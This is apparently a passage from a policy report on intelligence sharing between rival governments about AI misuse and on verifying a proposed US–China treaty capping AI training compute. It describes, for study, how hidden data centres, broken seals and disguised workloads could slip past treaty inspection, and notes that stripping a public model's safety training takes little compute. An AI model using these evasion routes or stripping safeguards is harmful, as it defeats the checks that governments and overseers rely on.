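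CAISI's place in the American government has become less certain, however. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, where companies could coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Foreign institutes know CAISI best, but the most sensitive information may now go to agencies they have no routine contact with.

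The G7 could connect some of these groups. Incident sharing was a main AI subject at its June 2026 summit in Évian, France, which executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended. Tanner and colleagues describe nine declarations from the summit but no agreed procedure for sharing incidents. A modest next step would be a common form and a named contact in each country. The G7 has no permanent secretariat to store classified files, but it wouldn't need one for unclassified warnings.

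### Legal limits and late warnings

Competing companies that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, especially if they then all refuse the same customer. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced that risk by exempting exchanges about cyber threats, if companies first removed personal data they knew to be unrelated. But its definition of a threat excludes acts that only violate consumer terms of service. Distillation through stolen payment cards would probably qualify as a threat, but distillation through ordinary paid accounts might not. The law also lapsed from October to mid-November 2025, between Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 and its publication of the case. Companies need clearer protection if governments expect them to share quickly.

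Privacy is a harder problem because the private material can be what an intelligence agency wants. Anthropic found that some Chinese developers were secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. One request came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing camera footage of a single person. Others exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic described these findings publicly and says in general terms that it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

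If a company routinely gave users' conversations to the US government, foreign customers would have good reason to avoid it, but a company that never shared them might fail to report a planned attack. A sensible rule would let companies share indicators of illicit activity freely but require a court order for the content of conversations, except in emergencies. US law already sets roughly this rule for providers of email and similar services, though how it applies to AI chatbots is less settled.

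Countries outside these groups often learn of a danger from the news. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written largely by Beijing researchers, assessed public information from 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border sharing of risk information was among the clearest gaps. An assessment of public information would not include secret arrangements, but these don't help countries that aren't party to them.

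Companies can warn some countries outside the alliance faster than governments can. Anthropic could tell GTG-1002's targets what it had found, whichever country they were in, without an intelligence agency's permission. Once an agency adds secret material to a report, a government outside the alliance may have to wait for several agencies that supplied the material to approve its release. Developers should therefore warn victims, and where possible their national cyber-response teams, before the report enters classified channels.

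## Why rival governments seldom share intelligence

A government that warns a rival may expose its sources to the state it most wants to hide them from. It may still gain from the warning if only the rival can stop an attack.

### Weighing a tip about a stolen model

Suppose an American informant inside a criminal gang reports that the gang is running a stolen frontier model on rented chips in China. The gang plans to attack payment systems in several countries, including the United States, and only Chinese police can reach the data centre. Washington gains by warning Beijing if:

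Harm the rival could prevent × chance that it acts > value of the source × chance that the warning exposes it

Say the attack would cost the United States 200 points and losing the informant would cost 300, because he could report on other thefts for years. Washington can choose how much to tell Beijing. The numbers are invented:

| What Washington tells Beijing | Chance Beijing stops the attack | Expected benefit | Chance of losing the source | Expected cost |
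|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, account and date | 50% | 100 | 40% | 120 |
| City and cloud company | 30% | 60 | 15% | 45 |
| A gang in China has the model | 5% | 10 | 5% | 15 |

The full warning isn't worth sending because it includes details that few people in the gang know, so the gang would soon work out who had talked. Leaving out some of those details reduces the risk more than the benefit, so the middle version comes out ahead, with a benefit of 60 points against a risk of 45. The vaguest version isn't worth sending either, because Beijing can hardly use it. Distrust may leave no version worth sending. If it halves the chance that Beijing acts on the middle version, the benefit drops to 30 points, less than the risk, and Washington sends nothing.

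The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this kind of choice a disclosure dilemma. They study intelligence and confidential company data that can show whether a state is breaking international rules. The discloser gains by incriminating a violator or clearing itself, but loses when others use what they learn, for example to avoid being watched or to compete with the company. Carnegie and Carson doubt that removing details helps much, since the recipient then can't check the claim and knows the sender has an interest in it. But they also point out that the dilemma disappears if the source is about to be lost anyway. If the informant were leaving the gang next week and were worth only 50 points, Washington would lose 20 points by sending the full warning and should send it.

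### What is different about AI

A tip about stolen weights could lead Chinese police to one of the best American models, whereas a tip about a bomb leads them to something their government already knows how to make. Beijing could arrest the gang and keep the copy. If the United States would lose another 100 points in that case, and the chance of it is one in five, the expected loss is 20 points, which cancels the gain from the middle version. American officials would take this risk seriously, since they have restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank access to the earlier Mythos model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

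Evidence of misuse can reveal a model's abilities and weaknesses even when it includes no weights. To help Chinese investigators recognise the gang's attacks, Washington might have to describe which software flaws the model finds and which requests get past its safeguards. Those details would help a hospital defend itself, but they would also help anyone who wanted to copy the model's abilities or misuse it.

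The gang may also have contacts in the rival's own intelligence services. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the gang works for a Chinese agency, which would ignore the middle version of the warning and certainly find the informant. The chance that Beijing acts falls from 30 to 24 per cent, and the chance of losing the source rises from 15 to 32 per cent. The benefit is now 48 points and the harm 96. Washington would therefore withhold the warning on a fairly small suspicion of such a link, and it could seldom rule one out.

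Waiting for better evidence also carries risks, because attribution is slow. Morrison (2019) writes in *China’s Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, a Congressional Research Service memo, that the American intelligence community reported in 2011 that companies had seen an "onslaught" of intrusions from China, but said it could not confirm who was responsible. If the chance of containing a stolen model halves every day as the thieves make copies, after a week it is less than one per cent of what it was at the start. A government can avoid some of the delay by reporting what happened without saying who did it. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose a channel for factual notices of this kind that would exclude intelligence.

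### Warnings of terrorist attacks

Rival governments sometimes share secret intelligence. In December 2017 the CIA told Russia about planned bombings in St Petersburg, and the FSB, Russia's security service, arrested seven people. Associated Press' *Putin thanks Trump for CIA tip over bomb plot* quotes the Kremlin as saying the information "proved sufficient to find and detain the criminal suspects". DW's *Putin thanks Trump for helping foil attack on St. Petersburg* (2017) cites Russian media reports that Putin also promised to pass on information about attacks on the United States. American investigators were looking into Russian interference in the 2016 election at the time, so bad relations alone don't prevent a useful warning.

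In March 2024, American officials warned Moscow that Islamic State was planning an attack and named the Crocus City Hall concert venue as a potential target, according to unnamed officials quoted by The Washington Post. Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as "outright blackmail". Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the venue. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the American information had been "too general".

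Both accounts may be partly true, because it is hard to guard a venue for weeks without knowing the date of an attack. The American embassy's public warning covered only 48 hours, and the attack came fifteen days after it. Some American officials guessed that the Russians had relaxed when nothing happened. The private warning also mentioned plans to attack a synagogue, and a day after receiving it the FSB announced that it had prevented such an attack. The Russians seem to have acted on part of the intelligence well before their president ridiculed the warnings.

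A government that warns a rival about an attack can also be suspected of involvement in it. After the concert hall attack, *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn’t mean the US ordered* (Asiedu and Jacobson, 2024) rebutted a claim that the warning showed American involvement. A similar accusation would be easier to believe about an attack carried out with an American AI model.

American officials have also mishandled a rival's warning. In 2011 Russia's FSB told them that Tamerlan Tsarnaev followed extremist groups. They decided he was no threat in the United States, where he lived, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. A government review found that officials had not followed up adequately, according to Newsday (2024). Officials who receive such a tip have to consider whether the rival is using them to harass one of its enemies. That suspicion is reasonable, but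 it occasionally has disastrous results.

Rules, as well as costs and benefits, shape this choice for American agencies. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a directive signed in July 2015, requires them to warn intended victims, including foreigners, or whoever protects them, of credible and specific threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. If it is unclear whether a threat qualifies, the agency should lean towards warning the victim. But a senior officer can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger a source, including a foreign partner's source.

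Theft of model weights would not trigger this duty by itself. A planned attack on a hospital network might, if patients were likely to die, though the case would be harder if the attacker wanted only money. The United States could reasonably extend the directive to AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, power grids and similar services, and China could adopt an equivalent. The extended directive would still need the waiver. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often they have used the waiver, so the warnings that became public probably give too favourable a picture.

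### Drugs and commercial hacking

The United States and China have also shared information against drug traffickers. In 2017 American investigators gave Chinese police a lead on people selling fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, to American buyers. A court in Hebei province convicted nine people in November 2019. The United States risked little by sharing the tip, because it came from an ordinary criminal investigation and American police could find other dealers if they lost that lead. The Chinese state also had no evident reason to protect the traffickers.

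Even so, the cooperation depended on wider politics. China suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two presidents agreed to resume it in November 2023, after fifteen months without police contacts. An AI arrangement that Beijing or Washington could suspend in a dispute might also be unavailable when it was needed.

The closest precedent for an agreement on AI theft is the cyber agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a competitive advantage. Each also promised to respond promptly when the other requested information about malicious cyber activity. Obama's government had indicted five Chinese officers the year before and was reportedly preparing sanctions. Segal's *The U.S.-China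 Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that, according to China's Ministry of Public Security, the ministry had a working hotline with the US Department of Homeland Security by August 2016.

The American security company FireEye counted 60 successful intrusions in February 2013 by groups it thought were based in China, and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 US–China cyber agreement, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* (2016). Chua's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (2017), concludes that the agreement accelerated the decline but probably wasn't a turning point, which seems the fairest reading of the timing.

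There are other explanations for the numbers. Chinese hackers may have become harder to detect, and Segal notes that the Russian company Kaspersky recorded a nearly threefold rise in Chinese hacking of Russian industries in early 2016. Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. An analysis in Lawfare argues that American exposure of the thefts helped this clean-up, so the result looked more like cooperation than coercion. If so, China acted on a rival's information largely because Xi already wanted to discipline the people it incriminated.

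By 2018, American assessments of China's compliance were mixed. Morrison reports that a US intelligence official said in August that the volume of Chinese activity was still "significantly lower" than before the agreement. In March, however, the US Trade Representative had found that China was still conducting and supporting thefts from American companies. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically", according to Firstpost. No official statistics on the thefts were public, so outsiders could not determine how well China was complying.

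The agreement was also vague about what it banned. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, observes that neither president said how commercial spying differed from spying for national security, which both tacitly accepted. China could claim that stealing technology with military uses was permitted. Fortune (2016) reported two intrusions that year at American firms with government contracts. FireEye thought the hackers might have been looking for military information, which the agreement did not protect. A frontier AI model has so many military and commercial uses that either government could defend almost any theft of one as spying for national security.

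These figures measure hacking, not how often either government answered the other's requests for information, which was the part of the agreement closest to intelligence sharing. They do suggest one way to share evidence without exposing secret sources. FireEye could publish its count because it came from the company's own work. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, makes the general case for using such evidence.

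### Intelligence given to the nuclear agency

A government can also give its evidence to an international body instead of a rival. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept the evidence secret, according to Carnegie and Carson. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, became a much better recipient in the 1990s, when it learned to protect what member states gave it and hired people who could interpret satellite images.

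A government first briefs a few named officials at the agency, who store the material securely. Experts then compare it with other evidence and may send inspectors. Finally, the agency publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. This helps because the government usually trusts very few of the countries it has to persuade. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the United States, which showed raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but also needed votes from Ghana and Estonia on the agency's board.

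Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that better protection of intelligence at the IAEA led to more intelligence sharing and fewer undeclared nuclear facilities. Their theory predicts the increase in sharing, but the fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to better protection because the agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the same decade.

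Independent checks have sometimes embarrassed governments that supplied intelligence. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks, the agency's experts found that they were forgeries, but the United States invaded Iraq anyway. In a later dispute about Iran's nuclear work, the governments that supplied documents behind the accusations did not always let the agency show them to Iran, which called the material fabricated. Withholding the documents protected their sources but made the accusations harder to answer and easier to dismiss.

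War crimes prosecutors faced the same choice in the 1990s. Carnegie and Carson write that after Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed. The international tribunal then adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, and the United States gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

### Could a neutral body do this for AI?

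Experts at a small international office could review Washington's evidence about the gang, question American officials, look at the cloud company's records, and then tell Beijing that the tip was credible. If their endorsement raised the chance of Chinese action on the middle version from 30 to 45 per cent, the expected benefit would rise from 60 points to 90. Even if the extra readers raised the risk to the source from 15 to 20 per cent, the expected loss would rise only from 45 points to 60. The net gain from sharing would therefore double, from 15 points to 30.

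The office might be even more useful for evidence that belongs to companies. For example, neutral experts could check the account data behind Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot AI without publishing customers' details or showing Moonshot how Anthropic detects copying. Governments already allow something similar in trade disputes, where companies submit confidential figures to the World Trade Organization. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have a process for keeping sensitive information confidential, and their interviews suggest that leaks are rare at the bodies they studied.

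One argument against sharing intelligence is the risk of spying. An official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He thought the arrangement was still worthwhile because it kept the secrets from everybody else. That reasoning is weaker for AI, since China and the United States are both very good at cyber-espionage and each would mainly want to keep its secrets from the other. Paul Triolo, a China and technology analyst, told VOA that the durability of the planned American–Chinese incident channel would depend on how sensitive information is protected. An office holding both countries' secrets would be a much more attractive target for spies than a telephone line.

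A neutral office also can't hide everything from the country it is warning. The IAEA can announce that a state has broken the rules without publishing the photographs, but Chinese police can't raid a data centre unless someone tells them which one. That location alone may reveal the informant. Checking the intelligence also takes time, and thieves can copy a model before the experts have met.

Governments would choose what evidence to submit to an international AI office. Carnegie and Carson expect states to incriminate rivals and protect themselves and their friends, so the office might receive plenty of American evidence about Chinese companies and very little about American ones. Beijing would soon conclude that the office was pursuing cases on the West's behalf. The IAEA can partly correct for selective tips by sending its own inspectors. An AI office would begin without that power, and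 governments would be reluctant to grant it because inspections would compromise secrecy. The office would also have difficulty finding staff, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies in question.

No existing body is an obvious host for intelligence sharing between rivals. The international network of government AI institutes excludes China, and the United States is unlikely to share secrets with the world AI organisation that China has proposed. Carnegie and Carson found that governments tend to avoid politically controversial reforms until a shock forces them to reconsider, so rivals might not agree on a host until after a serious AI incident.

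A neutral office seems worth trying for disputes about who copied or stole a model, because the evidence comes mostly from companies and a delay of a few weeks does little harm. It could start with cases that both governments want investigated, keep the files on computers with no outside connection, and let experts from each country question its methods. Governments should not share urgent tips from spies with the office, at least until it has kept less valuable secrets safe for some years.

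## Agreements between rivals and how compliance would be checked

Even as Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict nuclear exports to other countries. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States then invited the main nuclear exporters to talks in London, and seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, began meeting there in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under guidelines published in 1978, members would export listed items to countries without nuclear weapons only if the buyer promised not to make explosives with them, guarded them properly and accepted IAEA inspections. Members also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, since both processes can produce material for a bomb.

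The superpowers could agree on nuclear export controls fairly easily because both had plenty of nuclear weapons and neither wanted other countries to get them. Neither had to give up a weapon, and the inspectors went to the buyer's reactors, not to American or Soviet bases. Some of the worst arguments were among allies, because France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium and West Germany was selling enrichment technology to Brazil. The superpowers' shared interest also led them to exchange intelligence. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that Soviet satellites had spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and South Africa abandoned the site under Western pressure.

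The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are voluntary, and its record is mixed. It held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991, and Pakistan meanwhile bought many parts for its enrichment plant from European companies. Members added a list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. China joined in 2004. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade, so a powerful member could evidently win an exception for a friendly country. Even so, the group has lasted half a century, through several periods of very bad relations between Washington and Moscow.

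### Bessent's protocol

Bessent's proposed protocol against non-state actors resembles the nuclear suppliers' bargain, because both governments would remain free to build powerful models themselves. Very little else about it is public. During the Beijing summit, Lawder of Reuters wrote that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol for best practices. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk. A day later, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had already agreed to set up shared guardrails. Chinese descriptions were more modest. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write only that the presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, in a Tsinghua University essay collection titled *Development, Application,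 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

In Washington, opinions on the idea did not split strictly along party lines, according to Semafor. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted to see the details. "Best practices" could plausibly mean minimum security against theft, checks on customers and a promise to warn the other side when model weights are stolen. Since a gang with a stolen model endangers both governments, each has some reason to comply even if nobody is checking. But Beijing could hardly tell whether an American developer's security was adequate until someone had broken through it.

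### What the draft treaty would require

A treaty that limits the rivals themselves needs far more checking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify stopping. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign.

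The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer would have to submit all the code and data beforehand. Smaller runs would have no oversight. Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10²³ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the main limit is lower than what developers had already reached. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed limits, of which this is the strictest. One of the others is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷.

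Under the proposed treaty, every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared data centre. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update a register of these clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty would normally forbid sales to countries outside it, and the proposal cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as one precedent for this.

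The research restrictions are the most unusual part. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The paper expresses reluctance about restricting research, but cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after four years what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, and the compute limit would have little effect. To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. That might work for large laboratories but would be much harder with very small teams.

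Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously. A government that suspected a hidden one could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and at most twenty a year in any country. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The clause is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The AI treaty should adopt the same rule, which in a council of two would let either government insist on inspecting the other.

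The authors sketch a gradual introduction in six stages:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of very large training runs.
3. The governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
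4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under supervision.

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would be a small part of the second stage. Once the treaty was in force, governments would register the largest clusters on the first day and work down to the smallest. An appendix allows two years to register them all, which seems more realistic than the 120 days given in the treaty's own text.

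### Checking declared chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody has hidden any others. The paper proposes six mostly independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

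All of this is easier if inspectors know how many chips exist. Tracking each new chip from the factory, as the treaty requires, would reveal any that vanished on the way. It would miss chips sold before the records began, including those already smuggled into China, and it would require access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data covering 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. As of 2026, chipmakers and customs services hold much of the necessary data, but no international register exists. Ansari (2026), who rates the readiness of twenty methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks a register needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

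At a declared data centre, inspectors can compare the register with what is in the racks. They don't have to check every chip. If a share f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n chips at random:

Chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 2 per cent of the chips are missing and inspectors check 100 at random. Each check has a 98 per cent chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that all 100 are in place is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about an 87 per cent chance of discovering that chips are missing. That chance is nearly the same for a million chips as for ten thousand. If only half a per cent are missing, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and inspectors would need about 600 checks to raise it to 95 per cent.

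Even a small share of a large data centre can be dangerous. Two per cent of 100,000 H100s is 2,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about six days if they work at half their top speed, as the treaty proposal assumes. Inspectors would also have to visit several sites at once, because an owner could otherwise move chips between sites ahead of them.

Guards and cameras at the gates would make that harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as feasible in under two years. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. It allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now, but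 as of 2026 no agreement would let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, or the reverse.

Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared sites from the sample, however large it is, because they draw it only from chips on the register. Suppose a country owns a million chips, declares 900,000 and keeps all of those where it should. Then f in the formula is zero, and inspectors could check all 900,000 without finding a gap while the government used the other 100,000 to train any model it wanted.

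### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has tall cooling towers or big chillers that stand out beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in one test an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

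Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw steady power day and night, unlike most offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, as millions of ordinary businesses do. As of 2026, governments can use satellites without permission, but they need the local utility's help to get electricity records.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. The table combines the findings on satellites with the treaty authors' assumptions about speed:

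| H100s at the site | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless well hidden | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless hidden | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Seldom | 12 days | 32 years |
| 16 | No | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A site small enough to avoid satellite detection could finish an illegal run in days if the limit were 10²⁴ operations, but would need decades to reach a limit of 10²⁷. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would object that a model trained with just under 10²⁷ operations might already be dangerous. Better training methods also reduce the advantage of a high limit. If they continue to cut the compute needed to a third each year, the 10,000-chip site that needs three years to train a model today would need about four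 months to train an equally capable one two years from now. This is the best argument for the treaty's research ban, though it doesn't make the ban easier to enforce.

People who work at a hidden site can expose it whatever its size. Suppose 200 people know about a site, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. The real chances are probably lower, because a government hiding a site would also choose loyal staff and watch them closely. To raise them, the draft treaty would ban retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. In 2026 some laws protect whistleblowers at home, including EU law on breaches of its AI Act, but no international programme offers an engineer at a secret Chinese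 or American data centre a safe way out.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as limits get lower. They think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But they note that if governments tracked every new chip, the search would mostly be for old ones. Old chips wear out and become outdated, so starting production records early would gradually make the problem smaller.

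### Proving what a cluster computed

An inspector can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Since 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in three hours, monthly visits would be useless without a record of what the chips did between visits.

Cloud companies already keep part of that record for billing. Avellar and Grunewald propose that they use it to calculate each customer's total:

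Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. A customer who uses 1,000 of them at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days performs about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the treaty's limit. The companies would report twice a year, which is often enough to enforce an export rule but far too rarely to stop a training run. An auditor would also have to trust the company's logs and combine reports from several providers in case the customer had split the work.

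A rival would want better evidence than logs. In proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. It also gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each copy, so the verifier can detect any later changes. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks that the results match. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, repeating 50 intervals chosen at random would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing it.

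The method doesn't detect training that the developer never recorded. Inspectors would also need to measure how much computing the chips did and check that the declared jobs account for all of it. If the sensors show 1,000 hours of work at a site with 100,000 H100s and the records account for only 900, the missing 100 hours would be enough for about 35 illegal runs.

None of these methods is ready, and the ones a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, according to Ansari. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, though researchers are starting to. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the current that chips draw, and cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 that include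 training hidden inside ordinary use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Building meters into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough data centres had the new chips.

### When inspection helps the other side

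The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. An agreement has to make each side's weapons visible enough to show compliance, but not so visible that the other side could use what it learns to defeat it. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors who could prove he had no banned weapons would also help the United States attack him. American aircraft did bomb Iraqi security sites in 1998, after years of inspections.

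Their argument applies uncomfortably well to the AI treaty, because the register used to prove that a government has declared its chips is also a list of targets. The treaty would allow sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres that break the rules. The proposal even lists making chips easier to disable as an advantage of grouping them together. Chinese and American generals would notice this. Inspectors could also learn how a rival trains its models, which would be very valuable to a competitor.

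Missile treaties managed this conflict partly because inspectors could count missiles without learning how they worked. Counting AI chips is not enough, because the rules concern what the chips compute. That pushes inspectors towards examining code, data and model weights, which each side most wants to protect.

Privacy-preserving devices are meant to let inspectors check how a model was trained without seeing the model itself. For example, a sealed computer that both governments had examined could receive encrypted training records, repeat a random sample of the training and show only whether the results matched. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar instruments for nuclear inspections, which would confirm that a container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. They built prototypes, but the governments never put the system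 into use.

Each side would suspect a device built by the other. Washington would worry that a Chinese device gave false answers, and Beijing would look for a hidden transmitter in an American one. One remedy is to make many identical devices and let each government take apart a random sample before inspectors install the rest. This catches tampering in the batch, but not a flaw in a design that both sides have approved. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the secure areas of ordinary commercial processors. Ansari reports that on Nvidia's H100 this kind of protection covers work on only a single chip, while training a frontier model takes thousands. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around both the chip features and the attached devices until much more research is done.

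Ansari therefore recommends devices that reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, over devices that supposedly prevent it. This is sensible for uranium because a country that breaks a seal usually still needs weeks or months to make a bomb. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the owner of a very large data centre could break the seal and finish the run before inspectors arrived. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the run would take about four months, so the broken seal would be a useful warning.

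Good devices could protect most commercial secrets, if somebody builds them. They can't hide where a data centre is or how many chips it has, because inspectors need to know both. For the biggest commercial sites, disclosing this probably reveals little, since rival intelligence agencies already know where they are. Military and intelligence data centres are a harder problem. The draft treaty realistically allows gentler inspections there, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose those sites. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao expects mutual transparency to remain difficult for nuclear weapons and other strategic systems, and suggests that the two countries start with less sensitive subjects.

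An agreement with a high limit that covered only very large sites would have the best chance of meeting both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. It could also require something milder than a ban, such as one of Baker and colleagues' examples, a rule that developers must test whether future frontier models could help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. Inspectors would still have to confirm which model the developer had tested, but neither country would have to stop building.

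### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any of these agreements. A release is trivial to detect because the developer announces it, but as Meta found after the LLaMA leak, nobody can retrieve the copies that people have already saved.

The draft treaty largely accepts this for existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of their weights were public. The treaty limits further training of these models rather than their use, on the view that no one could stop people from using the public ones. But 16 H100s can complete a run of 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the treaty's limit for existing models, in less than a day, and removing a model's safety training often takes far less computation than that. A gang could therefore adapt a public model for its own purposes on chips that the treaty doesn't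 require anyone to declare.

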